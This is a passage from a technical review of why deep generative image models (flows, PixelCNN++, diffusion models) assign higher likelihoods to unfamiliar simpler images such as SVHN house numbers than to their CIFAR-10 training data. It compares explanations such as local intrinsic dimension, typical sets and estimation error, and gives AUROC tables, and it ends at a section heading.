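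Maximum likelihood training is also unaffected, since the stretching factor doesn't depend on the network's parameters. Dauncey and colleagues prove that the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the parameters is the same in all coordinates, and built a detector from the size of this gradient in each layer. For single images, with Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the detector's AUROC was 0.875 on SVHN and 0.516 on CelebA, compared with 0.860 and 0.368 for typicality. So a score that doesn't depend on coordinates can still fail to detect unfamiliar images such as faces.

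### High density with almost no probability

Kamkari and colleagues explain that a network can give images of house numbers a high density and still never generate them because the region around them has too little volume to hold much probability. They measure this volume through local intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which an image can change while staying in the region where the model concentrates its density. In a picture of a lollipop, the local intrinsic dimension is 2 at a point on the round sweet, 1 at a point on the stick, and 0 at a separate dot.

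One of their examples is a three-dimensional model made of two normal distributions. The familiar one has a standard deviation of σ in two directions and a much smaller ε in the third, so it looks like a thin sheet. The unfamiliar one has σ in one direction and ε in the other two, like a thin thread, and receives only a small share δ of the probability. The density at the centre of the thread is higher than at the centre of the sheet by a factor of about

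δσ / ε

With σ = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 10⁻⁸, the density is about 100 times higher on the thread, but only one sample in a million comes from it.

With images, the widths can be less extreme, because each missing direction multiplies the density by another factor of σ/ε. Suppose σ is only twice ε and the unfamiliar images vary in 100 fewer directions than the familiar ones. The density then rises by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Even if the region of unfamiliar images had a probability of only 10⁻²⁰, its density would be about 10¹⁰ times that of the familiar images.

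This would also explain why the inversion occurs in only one direction. House numbers vary in fewer ways than photographs of animals and vehicles, so a CIFAR-10 model can give them a high density while assigning them very little total probability. If a network trained on SVHN gave a high density to all such photographs, their larger volume would give them a large share of the probability, and the network would generate them. The geometry doesn't explain why the region of high density includes house numbers. To explain that, Kamkari and colleagues refer to the local pixel relations that Kirichenko, Schirrmeister and their colleagues studied.

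### A test with two thresholds

To estimate the dimension with a flow, Kamkari and colleagues compute the Jacobian of the inverse network, which turns latent values into an image. Its singular values measure how far the image moves when the latent values shift in each of 3,072 independent directions. A flow is invertible, so none of these values is exactly zero, but many are tiny. They estimate the dimension by counting the singular values above a cutoff. They set the cutoff so that the average estimate for training images matches one from local principal component analysis, which counts the main directions of variation among an image's nearest neighbours.

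Their detector accepts an image as familiar only if its likelihood and its estimated dimension each exceed a threshold. It rejects noisy images for their low likelihood and images of house numbers for their low dimension. The table gives AUROCs for flows. Omniglot contains handwritten characters from many alphabets.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Likelihood alone | Two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
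| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.391 | 0.655 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 |
| FashionMNIST | Omniglot | 0.085 | 0.864 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.996 | 0.996 |

For a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC on SVHN rose from 0.064 to 0.944. These figures are optimistic because each is the area under the best curve that any combination of the two thresholds can achieve, whereas a user would have to choose both thresholds without seeing the unfamiliar images. The AUROC for the combined rule also can't be lower than for likelihood alone, since setting the dimension threshold to zero restores the likelihood-only rule. Using either of two fixed cutoffs for singular values reduced the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.936 to about 0.73.

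Kamkari and colleagues did not use Glow for these results, because its samples contained visible errors. Their flows have a similar overall design but replace the affine coupling formula with a more flexible curve. Bomatter and colleagues add that computing the full Jacobian takes too long for the most expressive modern flows.

Generated images provide further evidence against density as a score. Kamkari and colleagues found that flows trained on CIFAR-10 assign higher likelihoods to images of house numbers than to images the flows generate themselves. Estimation error can't explain this result, because a flow is by definition a perfect model of the images it generates. Estimation error could still contribute when house numbers get higher likelihoods than real CIFAR-10 photographs, which differ from the generated images.

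Kamkari and colleagues don't consider the network's density correct at house numbers. They assume that the two datasets share no images, which would make the true CIFAR-10 density at a house number practically zero and the network's density there far too high. Le Lan and Dinh are more sceptical of this assumption, since even slight random noise makes any two sets of images overlap.

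## The view that the models estimate the density badly

If the process that produced CIFAR-10 could never produce a picture of a house number, the true density at every such picture is zero, and a network that assigns a high density there has made an estimation error. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) argue in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that such errors are the most plausible cause of the inversion. The question is still open, and Bomatter and colleagues (2026) list estimation error alongside other possible explanations.

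### Every detector fails on some data

A detector reduces an image to a single score, such as its log-likelihood, and rejects the image if the score falls in a certain range. Zhang and colleagues prove that for almost any such score, even one computed from the true density, there are unfamiliar distributions on which the detector does no better than chance.

The proof constructs a distribution Q that the detector cannot distinguish from the familiar distribution P. Many different images usually share the same score φ(x). Q produces each score exactly as often as P does, but gives some of the images with that score more probability than P does and others less. Whatever range of scores the detector rejects, it rejects equal shares of samples from P and Q, so its AUROC is 0.5.

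For example, let P be a standard normal distribution in two dimensions, where the density depends only on the distance from the centre. Suppose we draw samples from P and flip the sign of the second coordinate whenever the two coordinates have opposite signs. The new samples lie in only two of the four quadrants, but each keeps its distance from the centre and therefore its density under P. Neither this density nor the typicality score can be used to distinguish them from samples of P.

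A different score, the product of the two coordinates, can partly separate the new samples from the familiar ones. It is never negative for the new samples and has an AUROC of 0.75. Detection is therefore still possible, but the theorem means that nobody can call a detector good without saying which unfamiliar data it should detect. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), for instance, assumes that unfamiliar data are spread evenly, the case in which Bishop's rule is the best possible.

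### Objections to the typical-set explanation

According to the typical-set explanation, images of house numbers have a high density under the true CIFAR-10 distribution but almost never occur. If so, the CIFAR-10 source must be able to produce them, and Zhang and colleagues point out that no detector could then separate the two sources perfectly. This objection is weak, because their proof shows only that the error rate is above zero, and the rate could be too small to notice.

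They also show that a wrong model could then detect unfamiliar images better than the true density does. They treated a Glow network that Kingma and Dhariwal had trained on CIFAR-10 as the true source, generated 40,000 images from it, and trained a smaller Glow on them for only 50 epochs (passes through the data). The smaller network fitted held-out generated images worse than the original network did, at 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45, but separated them better from CelebA faces, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96.

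Zhang and colleagues consider this consequence implausible, but it can equally be taken as a reason not to use density as a score. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* uses a similar example to make that case. Familiar data follow a normal distribution centred on zero, and the model is a normal distribution whose centre can move. The model fits the data best with its centre at zero, but is the best detector when its centre is infinitely far to the left.

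Another objection is that the typical set is not the only small set that holds nearly all the probability, so these properties are no reason to prefer it. In the earlier coin example, replacing one typical sequence with the run of 100 heads would give a set of the same size with slightly more probability.

Measurements on photographs are also evidence against a narrow typical set. In *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) found that the log-probabilities of ImageNet images cover a broad range, with dense textures at the low end and sparse images at the high end.

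### How small the error can be

Networks trained on CIFAR-10 don't generate house numbers, so if they overestimate the density of house numbers, the error must involve very little probability. Zhang and colleagues use a simple example to show that very little is enough to make an unfamiliar image more probable than a familiar one. In the example, the familiar source produces a million images equally often, and a model moves some of their probability to images that the source never produces. In each row of the table, one of those images ends up slightly more probable than a familiar one.

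| Number of impossible images | Probability moved | Loss in average log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.01 nats |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001 nats |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.0001 nats |

They think house numbers may be in a similar position, because far more combinations of pixels form a textured picture than a smooth one.

In the Glow results of Nalisnick and colleagues, a network trained on SVHN encodes house numbers in about 4,322 fewer bits per image than a network trained on CIFAR-10 needs for its photographs. Suppose the mixture of two such networks described earlier gives the SVHN network a share w instead of 1%. House numbers then need at most log₂(1/w) bits more under the mixture than under the SVHN network alone. Their average likelihood is therefore higher than that of the photographs if w is above 2⁻⁴³²², or about 10⁻¹³⁰¹, which is far too small an error for any test set to reveal.

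Zhang and colleagues also tested whether PixelCNN++ can avoid the error. They trained it to raise the likelihood of FashionMNIST and lower that of MNIST, much as Kirichenko and colleagues had done with RealNVP. Averaged over five runs, the AUROC rose from 0.097 to 1.000, while the log-likelihood of FashionMNIST fell only from −1,550 to −1,562 nats, or by 0.02 bits per dimension. The architecture can therefore represent a density that fits the clothes well and gives the digits low likelihood. But the network needed examples of the digits to learn it, and the experiment can't show which density is closer to the true one, because the likelihood of the clothes hardly depends on the likelihood the model gives to digits.

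### Whether a perfect model would invert

For a perfect model, p equals P and KL(P ‖ p) is zero. By the entropy decomposition, the unfamiliar images then have the higher average likelihood exactly when

H(P) − H(Q) > KL(Q ‖ P)

Unfamiliar data can receive a higher average likelihood than familiar data even when the model has estimated the density correctly. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (Zhang and Wischik, 2022) gives the example of a model that has learned a standard normal distribution exactly and then receives data from a narrower one with the same centre. If the narrower distribution has a standard deviation of 0.1, its entropy is 2.303 nats lower and its KL divergence from the model is 1.808 nats. The average log-likelihood of the unfamiliar data is higher by the difference between these two figures, 0.495 nats.

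If P gives zero probability to even a small share of the unfamiliar images that Q produces, KL(Q ‖ P) is infinite and the images' average log-likelihood is minus infinity. The AUROC is less sensitive to such images. It would be only 0.01 if 1% of house numbers were impossible under P and the other 99% were more likely than any photograph, and it would reach 1 if all house numbers were impossible.

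Much of the disagreement about perfect models depends on whether the true density is above zero everywhere, as Le Lan and Dinh assume. Zhang and colleagues reply that changing coordinates can't give an impossible image a higher density than a possible one. Kim and Yoon assume "without loss of generality" that the KL terms exist, but an infinite KL term would prevent a perfect model from giving unfamiliar data a higher average log-likelihood than familiar data.

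Even a perfect model could give SVHN a higher average log-likelihood than CIFAR-10 if the two distributions overlapped only slightly. Suppose that a share w of the images from the CIFAR-10 source followed the SVHN distribution. The CIFAR-10 density P would then be at least w times the SVHN density Q everywhere, so KL(Q ‖ P) would be at most log₂(1/w) bits. If w were one in a billion, this limit would be about 30 bits per image, or 0.01 bits per dimension. A perfect model would then score SVHN higher on average if the entropy of CIFAR-10 exceeded that of SVHN by more than 30 bits. The Glow scores suggest a difference of 4,322 bits, though this is only a rough estimate.

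### Whether CIFAR-10 and SVHN overlap

Zhang and colleagues would not expect the CIFAR-10 source to produce a house number even with unlimited samples, but they acknowledge that this assumption cannot be tested. If none of the 60,000 photographs in CIFAR-10 came from the SVHN distribution, one could conclude with 95% confidence only that SVHN's share of the source is below about 1 in 20,000. Similarly, the classifiers that Just and Ghosal trained to separate the two datasets show only that the sources rarely produce similar images, which does not rule out an overlap of one in a billion.

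The answer also depends on what "the CIFAR-10 source" means. It could mean only correctly labelled photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, which don't include close-ups of house numbers. It could also mean the actual process of collecting and labelling pictures, in which a human mistake could let a house number in. But such mistakes could cause inversion only if they could produce the full variety of SVHN images.

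Just and Ghosal found a near-overlap even between clothes and digits. A flow trained on the main directions of variation in FashionMNIST gave handwritten 1s a clearly higher likelihood than other digits, apparently because 1s resemble trousers. A method for drawing maps of datasets also placed one picture of trousers among the 1s.

Dequantization with uniform noise doesn't create an overlap between two distributions, because the cubes of noisy copies around different images share no volume. The noise leaves the entropies and the KL divergence unchanged, so a divergence that was infinite for whole-number images is still infinite after dequantization.

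Normally distributed noise is unbounded, so adding it makes any two sources overlap, but the divergence between them can still be very large. Adding normal noise of standard deviation σ to two images a and b gives two distributions with a divergence of ‖a − b‖² / (2σ²) nats. If a and b are 32×32 colour images that differ by 20 intensity levels at every value, and σ is one level, the divergence is 614,400 nats, or about 289 bits per dimension. The entropies of two sources of 8-bit images can differ by at most 8 bits per dimension, so slight noise alone doesn't make a perfect model invert.

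These networks can't assign any image a likelihood of exactly zero. Glow and RealNVP have a positive density everywhere, and the logistic curves in PixelCNN++ give every intensity some probability. If the sources don't overlap, all three networks must have some error on images of house numbers, but this alone doesn't explain why they assign such high values to them.

### What a network's own samples show

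Because the true density of a photograph is unknown, researchers can test a network by comparing the likelihoods it gives its own samples with those it gives real images. If the network has learned the true distribution, the two sets of likelihoods have the same distribution. Just and Ghosal found that samples from a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10 had far higher likelihoods than its training images, and concluded that the network fitted the data poorly.

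The mismatch shows that the network's distribution differs from that of CIFAR-10, but it does not show how large the KL divergence is. Theis and colleagues described a mixture of white noise and an excellent model. If a plain grey image replaced the noise, nearly all the mixture's samples would have an extremely high likelihood, yet the mixture would encode photographs almost as well as the excellent model does. The mismatch also does not show that the density at house numbers is too high.

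Just and Ghosal call a match between the average log-likelihoods of a model's samples and of test images necessary but not sufficient for a good fit. In their results, a small masked autoregressive flow gave its samples an average of 2,161 nats and CIFAR-10 test images 2,088, which is fairly close. But a simple normal distribution gave the same test images 5,060 nats, so the flow fitted them badly.

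Kamkari and colleagues found the opposite mismatch in flows and diffusion models, whose own samples usually have lower likelihoods than real images. The table gives the AUROC when the familiar images are real and when the model generated them.

| Model | Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Real familiar images | Generated familiar images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.014 |
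| Diffusion | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.064 | 0.000 |
| Flow | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.970 |
| Flow | MNIST | FashionMNIST | 1.000 | 0.007 |
| Diffusion | MNIST | FashionMNIST | 0.996 | 0.000 |

The flow trained on MNIST gives clothes a lower likelihood than real digits but a higher likelihood than the digits it generates. Kamkari and colleagues suggest that this happens because the latent values that describe fine detail lie very close to zero when the flow processes a real image, which raises the likelihood. When the flow generates an image, it draws those values with a standard deviation of 1, so they are usually farther from zero and the likelihood is lower.

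These mismatches are evidence of poor fit, but they don't explain the inversion on SVHN. PixelCNN++ gives its own samples a likelihood that is too high and the flows give theirs one that is too low, yet both kinds of model assign higher likelihoods to house numbers than to photographs.

The flows' inversion on generated images occurs where the density is known exactly. However, that density is positive at every image of a house number, so the test includes the overlap that Zhang and colleagues reject for real photographs. Their own experiment with Glow as the true source has the same limitation, and they reported its result only for faces, not house numbers.

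### An experiment with a known density

To tell whether the failure comes from estimation error or from using the wrong score, an experiment would need synthetic images whose true density is known, including unfamiliar images that the source can't produce. Two simple sources illustrate what such an experiment could distinguish. In both, each pixel's intensity depends only on the pixel to its left, and the unfamiliar images are completely plain.

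| Change from the pixel to the left | Probability in source A | Probability in source B | Single logistic curve fitted to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0 | 0.394 |
| One level up | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.227 |
| One level down | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.227 |

Under the true density of source A, a familiar image takes an average of 1.5 bits per pixel to encode and a plain one takes 1. Plain images really do have the higher density, so the inversion is correct and density is the wrong score for detecting them. Source B never produces a plain image, so its true density would detect one perfectly. But a model limited to a single logistic curve puts the peak between the two possible changes. It assigns 2.14 bits per pixel to familiar images and 1.34 to plain ones, so this inversion comes from estimation error. The fitted models' likelihoods are inverted in both cases, so distinguishing the cases requires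 the true density.

PixelCNN++ uses several logistic curves and could learn source B. A useful experiment would use more realistic sources and compare the densities learned by PixelCNN++, RealNVP and Glow with the true density at the unfamiliar images.

Guth and colleagues made such a comparison for a different kind of model. Instead of images, they used samples from an equal mixture of two normal distributions in 1,000 dimensions, with the same centre but different variances. Nearly all the samples lie close to one of two spheres. A network trained only to match the slope of the log-density learned the slope well near the spheres but not between them, so it got the density of one sphere relative to the other wrong. Adding an objective that links the densities at different noise levels corrected the error. PixelCNN++ and Glow are trained differently, by maximum likelihood, so they need not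 have the same error.

Two networks trained on separate parts of ImageNet also gave nearly identical log-probabilities to each image. Errors due to the training sample would probably have differed between the networks, while errors due to their shared architecture and training method could be the same in both. Averaging five Glow networks didn't remove the inversion. If estimation error is the cause, it is therefore more likely to be systematic than an accident of the training sample.

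## Whether the effect disappears in other kinds of model

If the inversion comes from an error that convolutional networks share, it should disappear in models built differently. In 2019, Just and Ghosal claimed that it largely does. They attributed the high likelihoods of unfamiliar images to earlier models that use convolutions and coupling layers, and counted PixelCNN, RealNVP and Glow among them. Researchers have since found the inversion in flows without coupling layers and in diffusion models. It is still unknown whether it also occurs in fully connected flows that fit photographs well.

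### Fully connected flows and a normal distribution

Just and Ghosal tested three types of model. The simplest was a normal distribution with a full covariance matrix, which describes how each pair of pixel values varies together but nothing more complicated. The other two were masked autoregressive flows with fully connected networks. One had five layers with 100 hidden units each, and the other had ten layers, each with two hidden layers of 1,024 units.

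The third type was the block neural autoregressive flow, or BNAF. Like a masked autoregressive flow, it never uses later values to compute an earlier output. It passes each value through a small neural network whose weights on that value are all positive, rather than shifting and scaling it. The output therefore rises whenever the value rises, which makes the transformation invertible. With enough units, a BNAF can approximate any density. It needed too many parameters for CIFAR-10, so Just and Ghosal trained it only on FashionMNIST.

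They reported log-likelihoods in nats and plotted each intensity x as x/128 − 1. If they also trained on this scale, then

bits per dimension = 7 − (log-likelihood) / (D ln 2)

This gives 4.62 for the normal distribution on CIFAR-10. Papamakarios and colleagues found 4.63 for the same type of model, so the assumption is probably right. In the table, the unfamiliar images are MNIST digits for models trained on FashionMNIST, and SVHN house numbers for models trained on CIFAR-10.

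| Trained on | Model | Familiar images (nats) | Unfamiliar images (nats) | Familiar images (bits per dimension) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | Normal distribution | 294 | −31 | 6.46 | 0.865 |
| FashionMNIST | Autoregressive flow, 5 layers | 613 | −517 | 5.87 | 0.918 |
| FashionMNIST | Autoregressive flow, 10 layers | 1,749 | 1,267 | 3.78 | 0.735 |
| FashionMNIST | BNAF | 1,906 | 1,943 | 3.49 | 0.5 |
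| CIFAR-10 | Normal distribution | 5,060 | −199,300 | 4.62 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Autoregressive flow, 5 layers | 2,088 | −7,240 | 6.02 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Autoregressive flow, 10 layers | 4,776 | −1,471 | 4.76 | 1.0 |

The AUC in the last column differs slightly from the AUROC used elsewhere because Just and Ghosal fitted a logistic regression to the likelihoods. Such a regression can classify either high or low values as unfamiliar, so an inverted ranking could also score above 0.5. Only the averages show the ranking's direction.

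### Detection and fit on FashionMNIST

BNAF is an exception to Just and Ghosal's statement that every model they tested gave the familiar images an average likelihood at least as high as the unfamiliar ones. In their table, BNAF, which fits the clothes best, gives the digits a slightly higher average likelihood than the clothes. Its AUC of 0.5 means that the likelihood can't separate the two datasets at all.

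From the five-layer flow onwards, detection gets worse as the fit improves. Between that flow and BNAF, the code length for the clothes falls by 2.4 bits per dimension, while that for the digits falls by 4.5, from 7.95 to 3.42. The Glow network of Nalisnick and colleagues continues the trend, with 2.96 for the clothes and 1.83 for the digits. The weaker fully connected models may therefore avoid the inversion only because they haven't learned to encode simple images in few bits. Four models of different designs are too few to establish this, but they don't support the claim that the inversion is specific to convolutional networks.

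Just and Ghosal also noticed that larger models were usually worse at detecting digits, which they attributed to the difficulty of optimising them. To make training easier, they rotated the data with a singular value decomposition, so that each coordinate was a main direction of variation instead of a pixel. A rotation preserves volume, so the likelihoods before and after are comparable.

| FashionMNIST model | AUC before rotation | AUC after | Bits per dimension before | Bits per dimension after |
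|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive flow, 5 layers | 0.918 | 0.843 | 5.87 | 5.98 |
| Autoregressive flow, 10 layers | 0.735 | 0.862 | 3.78 | 5.30 |
| BNAF | 0.5 | 0.83 | 3.49 | 4.41 |

The rotation improved detection for the two larger models, but it also made them fit the clothes much worse, with BNAF losing 500 nats per image. One likely reason is that a rotation mixes the black background pixels with all the others, so a model can no longer raise the likelihood by predicting each black pixel with a narrow distribution. Digits have large black backgrounds, and their average log-likelihood under BNAF fell even more, by 1,269 nats. The rotation therefore seems to have improved detection more by removing the ability that gives digits high likelihoods than by fixing poor optimisation.

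Keeping only the 100 main directions of variation out of 784 raised BNAF's AUC to 0.991. But these 100 coarse features leave out most of the fine detail in an image, so this result doesn't show that BNAF's density over whole images ranks clothes and digits correctly.

### Conflicting results on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, all three of Just and Ghosal's models separated photographs from house numbers perfectly and in the right direction, but they fitted the photographs badly. Even the best of them, the normal distribution, needed about 3,560 more bits per photograph than Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow, which scored 3.46 bits per dimension. After the rotation, the ten-layer flow improved to 4.32 bits per dimension, still much worse than Glow.

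Poor fit alone may not explain the correct ranking. Nalisnick and colleagues found that Glow gave house numbers fewer bits per dimension than CIFAR-10 throughout training, presumably even when it fitted the photographs no better than these models do. This favours Just and Ghosal's view that something about the design matters.

However, their result for the normal distribution contradicts a later one by Wang and colleagues, whose normal distribution had an AUROC of only 0.02 on SVHN. The 2019 average of −199,300 nats for house numbers is also hard to understand. It corresponds to about 101 bits per dimension, compared with only 15.8 for Glow on images of random values. A normal distribution fitted to photographs should give smooth images a high density, as the two-pixel model showed.

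Other work on simple models is consistent with Wang and colleagues' findings. Osada and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Perkiö and Hyvärinen that measured image complexity by the log-density from independent component analysis. This method, which amounts to a flow with a single linear layer, gives simpler images higher densities.

The cause of the disagreement is unknown, but the two groups may have prepared the images differently. A fully connected model learns which positions in its input list belong to neighbouring pixels. If a program lists the values of SVHN in a different order from those of CIFAR-10, the model scores even a smooth image of a house number as if it were noise. This explanation is a guess, but until someone repeats the experiment, the three perfect scores are weak evidence that fully connected models avoid the inversion.

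### Flows built from residual blocks

Residual flows allow a more direct test of coupling layers, because they have none. Each block computes

y = x + g(x)

where g is a neural network that always changes by less than its input does. No part of the image passes through unchanged, and every output may depend on every input. To invert the block, a program starts with a guess for x and repeatedly replaces it with y − g(x). Suppose that g(x) = 0.5x and y = 3. Starting from 3, the guesses are 1.5, 2.25 and 1.875, and they approach the correct answer of 2.

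With J for the Jacobian of g, the volume term of a block is an infinite series:

log det(I + J) = tr(J) − tr(J²)/2 + tr(J³)/3 − …

In the example, J is 0.5 and the series adds up to ln 1.5, or about 0.405. The original design, iResNet, stops after a fixed number of terms, which biases the density. Its successor, Residual Flow (or ResFlow), chooses the number of terms at random and reweights them so the errors average to zero.

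Kim and Yoon trained both Residual Flow and Glow and reported AUROCs for the plain likelihood on ten pairs of datasets.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Residual Flow | Glow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.026 | 0.081 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.028 | 0.094 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.016 | 0.129 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.635 | 0.514 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.582 | 0.741 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 0.992 |
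| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.995 | 0.991 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.880 | 0.736 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 0.979 | 1.000 |

For all three networks trained on photographs and tested on SVHN, the inversion is stronger without coupling layers than with them. The inversion therefore doesn't require the predictions that coupling layers make from copied pixels. This comparison doesn't test whether convolutions are necessary, though, because image versions of Residual Flow normally use them.

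The FashionMNIST result isn't evidence that removing coupling layers prevents the inversion. Residual Flow ranks clothes above digits with an AUROC of 0.880, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues' Glow had an AUROC of only 0.133. But Kim and Yoon's own Glow also ranks clothes above digits. They enlarged the greyscale images to 32 × 32 pixels, copied the grey values into three colour channels, and used only five layers per block for these datasets. Any of these choices could have changed the ranking.

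### How flows and PixelCNN++ respond to complexity

Osada and colleagues found a higher latent density for simpler images in five flows: Glow, constant-volume Glow, iResNet, ResFlow and the integer discrete flow. The last maps whole-number images to whole-number latent values, so it has no volume term and, like PixelCNN++, assigns probabilities rather than densities. Because the effect had the same direction in such different designs, Osada and colleagues reject explanations based on a particular network structure.

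The latent density's sensitivity to complexity still varied with the design. It was lowest in Glow, higher in iResNet and ResFlow, and highest in constant-volume Glow and the integer discrete flow. When the volume term can't vary between images, any difference in their likelihoods has to come from the latent density.

To explain the pattern, Osada and colleagues derived the bound

(ε² / L²)(1 − P) ≤ C₁ exp(C(x))

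C(x) is the compressed size of the image per dimension, and C₁ is a constant. L limits how much the flow stretches distances near the image, and P is the probability of a ball of radius ε around the image's latent values. For a simple image the right side is small, so either P or L must be large. Osada and colleagues infer that simple images move towards the dense centre of the latent distribution and can also have a larger volume term. Part of the derivation rests on an experiment in which they slightly shifted an image's latent values in Glow and ran the network backwards. Simple images changed less than complex ones.

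The bound supports the inference about the volume term better than the one about the latent density. In 3,072 dimensions, a small ball contains almost no probability wherever it lies, so P is close to zero even at the centre. The left side can then be small only if L is large. This weakens the proposed mechanism but does not affect the measurements, which show directly that simpler images have a higher latent density.

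Osada and colleagues extended the argument to PixelCNN++, which can be seen as a flow with a single layer. They measured the AUROC of its likelihood on several datasets and on random noise averaged over square blocks. The published values appear to be reversed, since they include 0.834 for SVHN, where other studies found about 0.16, and 1.000 for single colours, where Serrà and colleagues found 0.006. The table therefore shows one minus each published value.

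| Unfamiliar images | Trained on CIFAR-10 | Trained on SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in blocks 2 pixels wide | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Noise in blocks 4 pixels wide | 0.635 | 1.000 |
| Noise in blocks 8 pixels wide | 0.011 | 0.332 |
| Noise in blocks 16 pixels wide | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Single colours | 0.000 | 0.030 |
| SVHN | 0.166 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | – | 0.981 |
| CelebA | 0.856 | 1.000 |

A PixelCNN++ trained on SVHN also shows the inversion when the unfamiliar images are simple enough. It gives noise in 16-pixel blocks a higher likelihood than house numbers in more than 99% of pairs. The correct rankings usually reported for networks trained on SVHN therefore depend on testing with more complex images. How simple the images must be for the ranking to flip also depends on the training data. Noise in 4-pixel blocks is hard to separate from CIFAR-10 photographs but easy to separate from house numbers.

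### Rankings from transformers and feature networks

Lu and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a wider range of networks. Besides PixelCNN++ and Glow, they tested iGPT, a transformer that predicts an image as a sequence, and a diffusion model trained on ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels. They ranked the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images from most to least likely under each network and measured how well the rankings agreed, rather than comparing datasets.

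They also included I-JEPA and DINOv2, which learn to describe images by lists of features and don't assign likelihoods. For these networks, they estimated a density by treating the features somewhat like the latent values of a flow. The network usually has fewer outputs than inputs, so its Jacobian isn't square and has no determinant. They replaced the volume term with

Σ log σᵢ

where the σᵢ are the nonzero singular values of the Jacobian. The result doesn't have to add up to one over all images, so it is a score rather than a true density.

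The table gives Spearman correlations between the rankings. The last two rows compare each network's ranking with two simplicity measures that use no trained network: a small JPEG file and small differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels.

| Compared with | iGPT | PixelCNN++ | Diffusion model | I-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iGPT | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| Diffusion model | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.46 |
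| DINOv2 | −0.02 | −0.07 | −0.05 | 0.42 |
| Small JPEG file | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Small brightness differences | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.59 |

The agreement between iGPT and PixelCNN++ matters for the architecture view because iGPT is a transformer, with no convolutions and no built-in preference for nearby pixels. The diffusion model agrees even more closely with PixelCNN++, although it was trained on different photographs. Glow also ranks smooth images as most likely and busy ones as least likely, and iGPT, PixelCNN++ and Glow all give their lowest likelihood to the same CIFAR-10 training image.

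DINOv2 is the exception, with a ranking almost unrelated to those of the three generative models in the table. Lu and colleagues suspect the resolution, since they had to enlarge the tiny CIFAR-10 images to DINOv2's much larger input size. On ImageNet photographs of eagles, the rankings from DINOv2, I-JEPA and the diffusion model correlated with one another at about 0.54 to 0.57, and with JPEG size at about 0.51 to 0.66. But resolution can't be the whole explanation, because I-JEPA and the diffusion model also received enlarged CIFAR-10 images and still ranked simple ones higher. Lu and colleagues think DINOv2's inductive bias also contributes.

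These correlations describe the order of images within one dataset. They make an inversion on simpler datasets likely, but they don't measure how often an image of a house number ranks above a photograph. For I-JEPA and DINOv2, they may reflect the features' sensitivity to small changes in a picture more than probability.

### Training a transformer on one image

Lu and colleagues also retrained iGPT on restricted data, as they did with Glow and PixelCNN++. The table gives the correlation with the ranking from full training, at two points during training.

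| Training data | iGPT | Glow | PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most complex 10% of images | 0.80 and 0.94 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.91 and 0.98 |
| One complex image | 0.96 and 0.94 | 0.89 and 0.84 | 0.13 and 0.13 |
| None (random starting weights) | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.02 |

The three networks seem to reach similar rankings in different ways. Glow's design produces part of the ranking before training. Its rankings after training on a single image correlate with the untrained ranking at 0.70 and 0.75, compared with 0.48 for the fully trained network. An untrained iGPT has no such tendency, but training it on one complex photograph produces nearly the whole ranking.

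Lu and colleagues take this as evidence that the networks don't simply reproduce the distribution of their training data. But a single photograph still contains about a thousand pixels, and a transformer could learn from them to expect each pixel to resemble the last one. The experiment therefore shows that a network doesn't need simple training images, though it may still learn about smoothness from the data. PixelCNN++ could have learned the same rule from its single image, but Lu and colleagues suspect that it memorised the image's colours and textures instead.

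### Diffusion models and rectified flows

Diffusion models now fit photographs better than Glow does, but the one that Kamkari and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 still assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN images than to CIFAR-10 images, to about the same degree as their flow model. This is the most direct evidence that the effect extends beyond the older model families.

The evidence for rectified flows is less complete. A rectified flow learns a velocity v that carries random noise to an image along a nearly straight path as a time variable t runs from 0 to 1. The log-density of the image x₁ is

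log p(x₁) = log p₀(x₀) − ∫ tr(∂v/∂x) dt

where x₀ is the noise at the start of the path, p₀ is its normal density, and the integral runs from 0 to 1. The trace plays the part of the volume term, because it measures how quickly the flow expands space around the path. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* estimates it with two random vectors at each step.

The CIFAR-10 test images with the highest likelihoods were plain and had small compressed files, while those with the lowest likelihoods were full of detail. This comparison used only example images, and it included no unfamiliar dataset or AUROC. In a related measurement on more images, the network's squared error in predicting a clean image from noisy copies grew roughly in proportion to the image's JPEG size, on both CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. This shows that simple images are easier for rectified flows too, although the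 error isn't a likelihood.

### A comparison at equal fit

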